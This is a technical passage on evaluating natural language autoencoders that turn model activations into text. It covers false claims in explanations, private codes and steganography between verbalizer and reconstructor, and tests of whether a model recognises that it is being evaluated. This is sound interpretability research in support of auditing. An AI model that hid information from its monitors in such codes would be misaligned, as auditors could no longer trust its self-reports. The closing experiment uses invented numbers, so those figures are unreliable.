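The same study measured how often explanations make claims that the text doesn't support. A second judge read the text up to the activation, divided the explanation into single claims and sorted these into supported, contradicted and unsupported. It left out predictions about the rest of the text and claims about the model's hidden computation. The table gives the results for four NLAs released by Anthropic, in percent:

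| Target model | Accuracy on questions about the text | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

For every NLA, more than three quarters of the checkable claims are unsupported by the text. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the text may not address it. But obvious inferences from the text counted as supported, so the high rate of unsupported claims is not just due to a demand for literal statements. Despite these errors, a reader can answer most questions about the text correctly. In a separate test on 500 other documents, the judge read only the explanation of each and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

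One of the paper's examples shows how an explanation can be both informative and wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell or Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text has just given somebody's real name. The invented surnames, two of which look a little like "Grizzell", may even help the reconstructor. A more cautious explanation could have avoided false claims by mentioning a real name without guessing it. The reward doesn't favour the cautious version, because it counts only the distance to the activation. As a verbalizer adds details that are roughly right but literally wrong, its explanations can become more informative while the share of false claims in them grows.

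Lek and colleagues find this pattern in their own training runs. They combine the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, $R$, with the number of writing defects per explanation, $D$, into a confabulation index at training step $t$:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The correlation between FVE and this index over the course of training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are less alarming than they may seem, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The index also depends heavily on writing defects, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Late in training, the share of bad claims had risen by at most 11 percentage points, about a sixth of its starting value. The defects had roughly doubled or more, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation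 to final counts of about 1.4 to 1.6.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained their Claude NLAs, while the writing got worse. So it is unclear whether reinforcement learning generally makes explanations less truthful. Neither study found that it makes them more truthful, even though one might expect false claims to hurt the reconstruction.

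*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that shows the same thing more directly. They warm-started one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the two reached almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70, so FVE alone could not show which NLA had learned from implausible descriptions. A language model judged 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6 percent of the second's. The second had started at 21 percent.

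Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model sort the claims of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA by how specific they were. Claims about themes, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were right more often than claims about named people or quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs. This is sensible advice, but a hard negative usually has the same theme as the truth and differs in a detail, and the explanations are least reliable on details.

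### Fewer false claims without vaguer explanations

A verbalizer can avoid false claims by saying less. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded factual accuracy throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but mainly because it became vague. For the announcement about Cornell and its Korean Language Program, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities. The new one described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" at what was probably a university. That description is correct, but it also fits thousands of other texts, and it would fit a hard negative about the same kind of event at another university just as well.

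Applying the reward only at the end worked better. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more with an additional score from Claude Opus 4.8. Opus checked claims about the text against the text, and predictions against four continuations sampled from the model. Specific, correct claims scored highest, and statements with almost no content scored close to zero. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, while a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, possibly because those concepts weren't in the text and Opus would have counted mentions of them as errors.

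Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward instead, so that it no longer depends only on one predicted activation. Compared with their ordinary NLAs, the new version lowered the share of checkable claims that were unsupported or contradicted from 83.7 to 71.9 percent for Qwen, from 77.8 to 60.8 for Gemma and from 81.3 to 72.8 for Apertus. Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within one percentage point. The hard-negative separation was about the same for Apertus and slightly lower for the other two. The researchers acknowledge that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Still, the results suggest that an NLA can lose many of its false claims and keep most of its information, although well over half of the checkable claims were still unsupported or contradicted for all three models.

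### Changing one claim and keeping the rest

The separation score measures what a reader can learn. It doesn't show whether the reconstructor, which supplies the training reward, notices a false detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft by Kevin Denamganaï, tests this by editing explanations. It uses the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and the 40 conversations from the section on shuffled activations. The score of a candidate explanation $c$ is the cosine between its reconstruction and the true activation:

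$$s(c, h) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

For each conversation, the NLA's own explanation $c_0$ competes with up to $K = 8$ wrong ones, $c_1$ to $c_K$. The result is the share of these comparisons that the original wins, averaged over conversations:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[s(c_0, h) > s(c_k, h)\big]\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives 50 percent for any number of rivals.

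Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, builds each rival explanation by changing one, two or four claims in the original while keeping its grammar, tone and length. Quotations are hidden during the rewriting and restored afterwards. Between 96 and 98 percent of a rival's tokens come from the original. Denamganaï treats a rival as false if the content that distinguishes it from the original doesn't occur in the conversation.

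Many rewrites failed to change the meaning. Replacing "benefits" with "advantages", for example, leaves a true claim true. A judge model labelled only 48 percent of the one-claim rivals as changed in meaning, and the main results use only those. The judge had labelled identical pairs as identical 97.5 percent of the time and heavily corrupted pairs as different every time, but these cases are too easy to show how well it handles a one-word change.

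The original explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but only 60.2 percent of comparisons with rivals that had one false claim. The standard error for the second figure was 6.7 points over the 35 conversations that had a confirmed rival, and the 95 percent interval of 47.1 to 72.8 percent includes chance. The win rates against rivals with one, two and four false claims were all between 56 and 65 percent, so rivals with more false claims were not clearly easier to beat.

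Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which is finding the activation that an explanation belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one. Good identification doesn't guarantee good discrimination, because ordinary NLA training rewards reconstructing one activation at a time and never compares a true explanation with a false one.

The geometry shows why the reconstructor reacts so little. Its output misses the true activation by about 22 degrees to begin with. Changing one token moves the output by 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. Treating these small angles as lengths on a flat surface, the new error is

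$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error grows by 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase Denamganaï measured for rival explanations with one false claim. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, almost any small random movement is nearly perpendicular to a given direction. The average increase is therefore about what an arbitrary small movement would cause, so it is not evidence that the reconstructor distinguishes false claims from true ones.

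### Swapping words instead of claims

A win rate slightly above 50 percent could mean that the reconstructor notices falsehood, or only that it dislikes edited text. Denamganaï therefore replaced single words mechanically, without trying to change a claim. Each way of choosing the new word had a flaw, which led to the next:

| Source of the new word | Flaw in the previous version that it removes | Win rate of the original |
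|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer's highest-ranked alternatives | – | 50.9% |
| Only alternatives the verbalizer finds plausible | Some words were practically impossible in their place | 49.2% |
| Explanations of other conversations | A plausible alternative may be true | 49.0% |
| The same, with matching part of speech | The new word may be ungrammatical | 50.6% |
| The same, and absent from the conversation | The new word may fit the conversation by accident | 48.0% |
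| The same, and not close in meaning to the old word | The new word may be a synonym | 49.8% |

All six mechanical swaps are at chance, while the fluent false claims are at 60.2 percent. Before the experiment, Denamganaï had predicted that the fluent claims would be harder to reject. He takes the reversal as a sign that the reconstructor is only weakly sensitive to whether a claim is true.

The evidence for this is thin. In direct comparisons within conversations, the original explanation beat rivals with one, two and four false claims more often than it beat their matched word swaps, by 14.5, 9.9 and 14.3 points (p = 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075). Only the first p-value is below 0.05, and it would not be after correcting for three tests. That result also depends on a control that happened to score only 41.8 percent. The six baselines in the table are more stable, but adding baselines doesn't make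 the 60.2 percent more certain. The last kind of swap inserts a word that is grammatical, absent from the conversation and different in meaning from the word it replaces. Such a swap should often make a claim false, yet the original explanation beats it no more often than chance.

Rivals might also score worse because an outside model wrote part of them. Denamganaï had the same model paraphrase explanations without changing their meaning. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as switching to another activation's explanation did. Unfamiliar wording therefore probably had little effect on the rivals, which change far fewer words. But light paraphrases still increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim did, so rewording a true explanation usually worsens its score more than inserting a false claim does.

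### Was the original true?

The experiment assumes, as Denamganaï states, that the NLA's own explanation is true. This is hard to reconcile with Lek and colleagues' finding that 92.6 percent of the claims from a released NLA of the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim is already false, the edit replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect scoring method would not be expected to rank the original higher.

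Let $q$ be the share of comparisons in which the original claim is true, and $w$ the win rate in those comparisons. If the other comparisons are coin flips, the overall win rate is

$$q\,w + (1-q)\cdot 0.5$$

An overall rate of 0.602 would then mean a $w$ of 0.70 if half of the original claims are true, and a $w$ of 1 if only about 20 percent are. The low win rate could come from false original claims as well as from a reconstructor that is insensitive to false details. The two studies used different texts and judges, so the 92.6 percent figure can't be applied directly. Checking each original claim against the conversation before editing it would settle the question. This objection applies less to the geometric result, which shows how little a small edit moves the reconstruction, whether or not the original claim was true.

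Dingeto reached a similar conclusion with a different test on a released NLA for the same model. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and counted a claim as grounded if the reconstruction score fell by more than a set threshold. Only 2.1 percent of the claims counted as grounded at a threshold of 0.05, on a scale where a perfect copy scores 1, compared with 4.2 percent at 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. He also found that edits that change more than the intended claim can make the percentage look several times higher.

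Dingeto describes his 2 percent as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a separate check, a related method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. He considers it a more reliable finding that the gist of a text is easier to recover than its details. After correcting for chance, probes recovered the gist from single activations with about 18 percent accuracy and specific facts with only about 6 percent. Many details may therefore be missing from the activation. If it doesn't encode whether the user asked about trademark or copyright law, a verbalizer can only guess, and the reconstructor's output should not depend on which one the explanation names.

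This may partly explain why the two kinds of hard negative give such different results. The paired texts in the study by Lek and colleagues can differ in tense, sentiment or subject, which an activation is likely to encode, and the judge reads the words of the explanation directly. The edited rivals often differ in only one noun, and the reconstructor condenses the whole explanation into one vector. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" may barely alter that vector, even though a person reading the explanation would notice the difference.

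Denamganaï regards his score as generous to the NLA, because it uses the true activation, which a human auditor never sees, and a reconstructor that was trained with the verbalizer. But cosine may be a poor way to use the reconstructor's output. A small trained classifier given the same output scored 0.903 on a different task, separating original explanations from altered ones, while cosine scored 0.533. The classifier may have learned only to recognise altered text, and Denamganaï hasn't yet tried it on the rivals. His results also come from one released NLA, one random seed and one activation per conversation, so a replication with more conversations and checked originals could produce considerably different results.

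### When the transcript can't supply the right answer

Every edited rival explanation makes a claim that a reader can refute by checking the conversation. But auditors are usually more interested in what a model believes or intends, and hard negatives for those claims are more difficult to build because nobody knows the right answer.

Evaluation awareness is a good example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector to Claude Opus 4.6's activations to steer it towards or away from the idea of being tested. They also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The NLA's mentions of testing rose and fell with the steering, and they were no more frequent than before on any of the eleven rewritten evaluations, though some differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen if the activation encoded only that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of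 a benchmark. None of these experiments separates "the model believes it is being tested" from "the prompt looks like a test". The objection is weaker for the steering than for the rewritten prompts, because the vector came from a prompt stating explicitly that the model was being tested. Even so, the vector might represent the subject of testing and not a belief about the model's own situation.

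When the correct explanation isn't known, experiments on behaviour can be used to check claims instead. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the false claims come from edits that the investigating agent thought promising enough to try, so they are plausible, and the measured behaviour shows whether each claim is true. Bazzani and Mossing similarly compare 438 wrong answers that a misleading hint caused with 438 that the model also gives without the hint, matched for question difficulty. Every case in both groups contains the hint and a wrong answer, so an explanation that mentions only these doesn't help to tell the groups apart.

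Denamganaï proposes a still stricter version, in which researchers keep the transcript unchanged and steer the model into one of two internal states, such as two personas. Because the transcript is the same for both states, someone who read only the transcript would be right half the time, and anyone who did better would have to be using the activation. The researchers would need to confirm from the model's later behaviour that the steering had produced the intended state, and check that the steered activations still resembled those the verbalizer was trained on.

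## Rewriting, reordering and deleting parts of an explanation

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that are trained together could develop a private code, in which a word or punctuation mark helps the reconstructor in a way no reader would guess.

Researchers test for such a code by rewording an explanation without changing its meaning and measuring how far the FVE falls. They can also delete a claim or a paragraph to see how much the reconstruction depends on it.

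### How a private code can form

Suppose a verbalizer writes "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest, and "forest" whenever it takes place at a market. A reconstructor trained on these texts will learn to return a forest activation for "market", and the swap costs nothing. The same is true of any rule $g$ that turns every explanation $z$ into another text, as long as it never turns two different explanations into the same one. Knowing $g(z)$ is then as good as knowing $z$, so

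$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid g(z)] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

and an ideal reconstructor reaches the same FVE with either text. The reward can't favour the honest wording over the recoded one. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it do.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* relates this to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, a speaker sends a signal about something only the speaker can see, and both players win if the listener's action fits what the speaker saw. Any signal works if the players use it consistently, so its meaning depends only on their convention. Two models that train only with each other may develop conventions that nobody else shares, and these would fail for a new partner such as an auditor.

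Shuffling activations doesn't reveal a hidden code, because coded and uncoded explanations depend equally on their activations, so both scores fall by the same amount. A keyword template made from the source text contains none of the verbalizer's wording, so it can't test that wording. A template made from the explanation preserves any code in the keywords. It discards any code in the punctuation or word order, but the resulting drop in FVE can't be distinguished from a drop caused by losing the grammar.

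Dingeto found private codes in an artificial setting where he knew the true content of every activation. He trained small language models on 120,000 stories, each made by filling a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then trained NLAs on activations from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation puts her at a market with a mirror and adds that she later paints. It still scores 0.94, where 1 is a perfect copy. Replacing "market" with another place lowers the score by 0.10, replacing "mirror" by 0.11 and replacing "paint" by 0.14. Replacing the correct name, "Mia", lowers it by only 0.01. The model hasn't read about any activity yet, so "paint" can't be raising the score by describing one.

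Codes like this appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, which covered two kinds of story. To check that the codes were private, he scored the explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the template that carried codes, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so a worse reconstructor alone would not explain the drop.

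Testing with an independent reconstructor can also distinguish a code from an error that helps because of its ordinary associations. The false mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* would probably help any reconstructor, because English text associates that title with Korean dynasties. But "market" helps to reconstruct a forest only if the reconstructor has learned that code.

It is unclear how often NLAs for large models develop such codes. Dingeto's models are tiny, and their explanations use a short, fixed list of words. He thinks the false details from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B arise instead because the correct details are mostly missing from the activation.

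### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

For a transformation $T$, such as a paraphrase, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathrm{FVE}(z) - \mathrm{FVE}(T(z))$$

with the original reconstructor frozen. Retraining was important for templates, but here it would defeat the purpose at first, because the test is about what this particular reconstructor relies on. A small drop is good evidence that it doesn't rely on whatever the transformation changed. A large drop could mean that the transformation destroyed a code, removed some of the meaning, or produced a kind of text that the reconstructor handles badly.

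Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried five transformations on the explanations of their Claude NLAs:

| Transformation | What it should keep | What kind of code it could break | Drop in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the bullet points | Every word within each point | The order of the points | Small |
| Paraphrase | All claims | Choice of words and sentence structure | Small |
| Translation into French | All claims | English wording and spelling | Small |
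| Rewrite for coherence | Claims that don't contradict each other | Odd wording and contradictions | Substantial |
| Summary in two or three sentences | The main points | Nearly all of the original wording | Substantial |

The drops for shuffling, paraphrase and translation did not grow during training. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text), but they expect that enough further training would produce it.

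They don't count the larger drops as clear evidence of a code, because the coherence rewrite and the summary also remove content. This is reasonable, especially for the summary, which has much less room. The coherence rewrite is a harder case. In an example from the previous section, an explanation gave one person three wrong names. A coherent version would have to drop at least two of them, and the reconstructor might lose useful hints about how the real name sounds. But a reader can't get much from three contradictory names, so those hints would be closer to a code than to a description.

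The drops for these two transformations may also have grown late in training. A question test could show whether that is a concern. If a reader answers questions just as well from the coherent version but the reconstructor does much worse with it, the lost information was of little use to readers.

Dingeto provides exact figures for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. He reports centred cosine, and the last column squares it to give a rough upper limit for the FVE:

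| Change to the explanation | Centred cosine | Highest possible FVE (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The paraphrase keeps 89 percent of the cosine but at most about 80 percent of the variance. This is a bigger loss than one would expect from Denamganaï's test on the same NLA, in which paraphrases barely changed the reconstruction. The paraphrases in the two tests may have differed in how freely they reworded the text.

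Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor responds to the gist of an explanation and not to its exact wording. His results are evidence against a code in function words such as "of" and "the", since masking them worsens reconstruction fairly little. They are less informative about content words, because masking those removes the meaning along with any code.

The result for masked function words is the closest to a measurement of keyword templates. Masking keeps all the content words in their original order, and the cosine stayed at 0.72. The cosine fell to 0.32 when Dingeto shuffled the words instead. Word order may therefore convey a lot, or the frozen reconstructor may just be bad at reading scrambled text.

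Unfamiliar text can have a large effect. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original passage instead of an explanation, it scored only 0.27, even though the passage determines the activation. He attributes only part of this gap to the reconstructor's specialisation in explanations. But specialisation probably accounts for most of it, because the retrained reconstructor in the section on templates reached an FVE of 0.81 from the exact last 64 tokens. A large drop is therefore a good reason to train a second reconstructor on the transformed texts, as with templates.

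The rewriting tests detect codes in the form of an explanation, such as its word order or its choice between synonyms. They can't detect a code made of false claims, because rewriting preserves the claims. They would have missed the code in the story about Mia, for example, because a good paraphrase or French translation of "Mia is at the market" still places her at a market. Detecting such a code requires an independent reconstructor or a comparison with the source text.

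The same limit applies to a proposal to paraphrase explanations during training. An unrelated language model, or several in turn, would rewrite every explanation before the reconstructor reads it. The verbalizer would then rarely earn a reward for a code that depended on an unnecessary adjective. This seems worth trying, but the verbalizer could still earn a reward for writing "market" in place of "forest". Paraphrase would also become less useful as a test, since the NLA would have been trained to pass it.

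### Deleting single claims

If the reconstructor responds to meaning, deleting a true claim should increase reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and judge each claim against the source text. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error.

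On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. But both patterns were noisy within individual transcripts, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on single claims. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a claim is true just because deleting it raises the error.

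Some of the noise is probably due to repetition. If two snippets both mention Korean history, deleting either one may change almost nothing, even though deleting both would do a lot of harm. True claims may also matter more on average because they tend to be broader, rather than because they are true. Claims about themes are more often true than claims about details, and themes probably account for more of the variance. Comparing true and false claims of the same specificity would help separate the two explanations.

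Sloppy editing can also distort the results. Dingeto tried two language models for replacing claims. One changed exactly one claim 68.4 percent of the time, and the other did so 99.3 percent of the time. The failed edits made the reconstruction appear to depend on the claims about seven times as much as it did.

Lek and colleagues point out that the deletion results led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to expect fewer false claims after more training, but the number didn't fall. The verbalizer can keep a false claim that is less useful than a true one, as long as it reduces the error more than what the verbalizer would otherwise have written in its place.

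### Deleting whole paragraphs

In an informal test on the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, the experimenter deleted larger parts of the explanations. He generated explanations for 20,000 random tokens from ordinary documents and 20,000 from chats. Nearly all the explanations he read had three paragraphs. One described the kind of document and its subject, one quoted and explained the nearby text, and one described the last token and what might follow it.

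Deleting the paragraph about the last token raised the reconstruction error far more than deleting both of the other paragraphs. The explanations include this paragraph because of the warm start, for which Claude was prompted to end its summaries with a point about the very end of the text. Activations at full words were easier to reconstruct than at spaces and punctuation. The experimenter suggests that a word such as "rhythmic" already reveals much of what the model is processing, while a space can occur in almost any context.

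He also tried replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation. This was consistently worse than deleting them. A simple model shows why. Suppose each paragraph $i$ adds its own vector $r_i$ to the reconstruction, and these vectors average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the remaining error $L$. Let $S_i$ be the average squared length of $r_i$. Then

$$\text{error after deletion} = L + S_i, \qquad \text{error after random replacement} = L + 2S_i$$

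Deleting a paragraph removes its correct contribution, and replacing it with a random one also adds an incorrect contribution of the same average size. For an NLA with an FVE of 0.70, deleting a paragraph that accounts for 0.40 of the variance would lower the FVE to 0.30, while replacing it would lower the FVE to −0.10. Replacing every paragraph would give −0.70, the same as re-pairing whole explanations in the shuffled-activation control.

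Replacing a paragraph with one from another explanation therefore makes the original look about twice as important as it is, even though the replacement has the right length and style. Deleting the paragraph avoids this problem but leaves an unusually short text, which may itself cause reconstruction errors.

One alternative is to average the reconstructions from many random replacements before computing the error. In the simple model, the incorrect contributions then cancel, and the result approaches that of deletion while every text keeps its normal format. Another is to replace words with neutral filler. Dingeto masked the words of a claim this way and found that the drop in score almost perfectly predicted which claims his more careful replacements would identify as important (AUROC 0.997). This supports filler as a low-compute way to measure what the reconstructor depends on, but it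 does not show whether a claim is true.

### Changing the warm start

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start, from which an NLA first learns to write, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning. All their NLAs were for Qwen2.5-7B, with explanations of at most 150 tokens.

In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer reliably copied this sentence after the warm start, but the sentence disappeared from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. A constant sentence gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it uses tokens that could provide some.

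In a second version, meant to be harder to remove, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6 percent did. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions, neither of them admiring, one of which was about a graduate of Carthage College.

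Reinforcement learning removed opinions that Claude had put into the warm start and that were unrelated to the activations, despite the penalty for moving away from the warm-start style. An auditor therefore has less reason to worry that a recurring theme in the explanations is just a habit of Claude's, at least if that theme doesn't help with reconstruction.

Some false statements do help. For the third version, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to find the important features of each text and then write something false but related to them. For example, Claude claimed that the craft in a Latin American textile workshop came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the NLA for this version had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary one. Reinforcement learning closed almost all of this gap, but the plausibility of this NLA's claims rose only from 0.08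 to 0.7 percent.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in descriptions that were otherwise false. The paragraph test on Gemma suggests that this matters a great deal, and so does a further run in which they cut the warm-start descriptions to the final paragraph. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 rounds, close to the ordinary NLA's 0.70. However, its verbalizer could have learned to mention the subject in the same paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the last token alone is enough.

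The other explanation is that the false statements varied systematically with the text. If Claude tends to invent certain falsehoods about textiles and others about music, a reconstructor can learn to work backwards from them to the text, as with "market" and "forest". Repeating the warm start with the last word also made false would help show how much each explanation contributes. If the FVE still approached 0.70, the reconstructor would have to be getting most of its information from systematic falsehoods.

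### What a similar FVE means for the reader

Both NLAs explained the same passage, a blog post on strength training that breaks off in the middle of the word "exercise". The ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment aimed at elderly people. The NLA with the false warm start described a book about designing exercise programmes. Both mentioned exercise and the fragment "exer", and both got most other details wrong. Their FVE was nearly equal, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

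A comparison between models also shows that a reader can't rank NLAs by truthfulness using FVE alone. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE than theirs (0.61 versus 0.70), yet a far larger share of its claims are plausible. About 64 percent of its claims about themes were plausible, and 24 percent of its claims about details. The comparison isn't controlled, because the target models and judges differ.

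Readers usually can't use the source text to check claims about what a model believes or intends. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat such claims as testimony and their absence as proof of innocence. The false warm start supports this concern, since an explanation can serve its purpose in training without being a true report.

A false explanation can still be useful if its wording varies reliably with something the auditor cares about. In Dingeto's stories, someone who had worked out that "market" meant a forest could have read the code quite well. To use such an explanation, the auditor has to learn what a phrase indicates from cases with known answers, instead of assuming its dictionary meaning.

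## Running the controls together and reading the result

Each control removes a different source of information, so the results are most useful when you run several controls on the same activations. The hypothetical experiment below shows how to combine the controls. Its numbers fit the formulas in the earlier sections but are not real measurements.

### An invented experiment

Suppose a team trains an NLA on web documents and keeps 400 other documents for testing. It takes the activations at five random tokens of each test document, 2,000 in total, and has the verbalizer explain each one. It also builds a template for each activation from the TF-IDF keywords of the source text.

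| Text | Activation | Reconstructor | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Its own | Original | 0.70 |
| Explanation | From another document | Original | −0.70 |
| Explanation | From another document | Retrained on re-paired data | 0.00 |
| Template | Its own | Original | 0.20 |
| Template | Its own | Retrained on templates | 0.45 |

Both re-paired scores are as expected, so the explanations depend on their activations. They could still be little more than topic labels.

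Retraining halves the gap between templates and explanations, so the fair comparison is between 0.70 and 0.45, a gain of 0.25. Dividing the gain by the variance that the templates leave unexplained gives the normalised gain:

$$G = \frac{F_{\text{explanation}} - F_{\text{template}}}{1 - F_{\text{template}}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.45}{1 - 0.45} = \frac{0.25}{0.55} \approx 0.45$$

FVE is the same calculation with the mean activation as the baseline instead of the template. Dingeto's score uses mismatched activations as the baseline.

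The templates come from the source text, so they may contain words that the explanations lack. Training a third reconstructor on both texts together would show how much they overlap. If it scored 0.78, the explanations would add 0.33 to the templates' score, and the templates would add 0.08 to the explanations' score. With ideal reconstructors, both texts together can't score below the explanations' own 0.70, so the explanations must add at least 0.25.

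No verbalizer is likely to reach an FVE of 1 in a few hundred tokens, so a normalised gain of 0.45 doesn't mean the explanations achieve 45 percent of what is possible. Normalised gain also becomes unstable when the baseline is high. An improvement from 0.95 to 0.97 gives a normalised gain of 0.40, although the raw difference is only 0.02. It is best to report both the normalised gain and the raw difference.

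### Three other patterns

Small changes to these results would support quite different conclusions:

| Pattern | Explanations | Retrained templates | Retrained shuffle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.00 | The explanations add something to the keywords |
| The template ties | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.00 | FVE gives no sign that they add anything |
| The shuffle scores above zero | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.12 | None until the team finds the error |
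| The gain vanishes within topics | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.00 | The explanations only convey the topic better |

**The template ties with the explanation.** The normalised gain is now 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03. But the two texts could contain different information that improves reconstruction about equally. For example, the keywords might convey the subject while the explanation conveys the tone and the last token. The reconstructor trained on both texts would then score well above 0.70. If it also scored 0.70, the explanations would add nothing it could use beyond the template.

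**The shuffle scores above zero.** A re-paired explanation should contain no information about its new activation, so a score of 0.12 points to an error in the experiment. One possible cause is train-test leakage. Suppose the shuffle pairs all of document A's explanations with document B's activations, and both documents have tokens in both the training and test sets. The reconstructor can then memorise that texts about A go with B's activations, which helps it on the test pairs.

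A useful check is to train a reconstructor on a constant sentence. If it also scores 0.12, the pairs aren't the problem, and the team has probably computed FVE with a mean that doesn't fit the test activations. Leakage may raise each score by a different amount, so subtracting 0.12 from the other scores would not correct for it. The remedy is to split the data by document. Lek and colleagues take ten tokens from each training document but use each document in only one of three training stages. Web collections also contain near-copies of the same page, which the team should remove before splitting.

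**The gain vanishes within topics.** To test for this, the team adds the correct topic label to every explanation and every template, then retrains both reconstructors. Suppose that half of the variance lies between topics, and that the label raises the templates' score from 0.45 to 0.70 but leaves the explanations' score at 0.70. The explanations' original gain then came entirely from conveying the topic. This could easily happen if a passage about football consists mostly of players' names. The explanation would contain the word "football", while the template's keywords would be surnames that the reconstructor may not recognise. Such explanations would be little help to an auditor comparing two conversations about football.

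Even in the original example, the team would need a text-only control to find out whether the gain of 0.25 includes anything an auditor couldn't learn from the input.

### How certain the gain is

**Pairing.** Some activations are hard to reconstruct from any text, such as those at spaces and punctuation marks. If the explanations and templates were tested on different activations, chance differences in difficulty would add noise to the comparison. The team should therefore subtract the two errors for each activation and average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference between conditions A and B:

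$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both standard errors are 0.020 and $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, compared with 0.028 without pairing.

For a similar reason, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares true and false explanations only within a conversation. Otherwise, a true explanation could outscore a false one just because its conversation was easier. The draft acknowledges that its score in effect allows a different threshold for each conversation, whereas a deployed monitor would need one threshold for all of them.

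The verbalizer samples its words at random, so averaging over several explanations per activation also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can detect differences several times smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. For an NLA, a lower temperature would produce different explanations from those an auditor normally reads.

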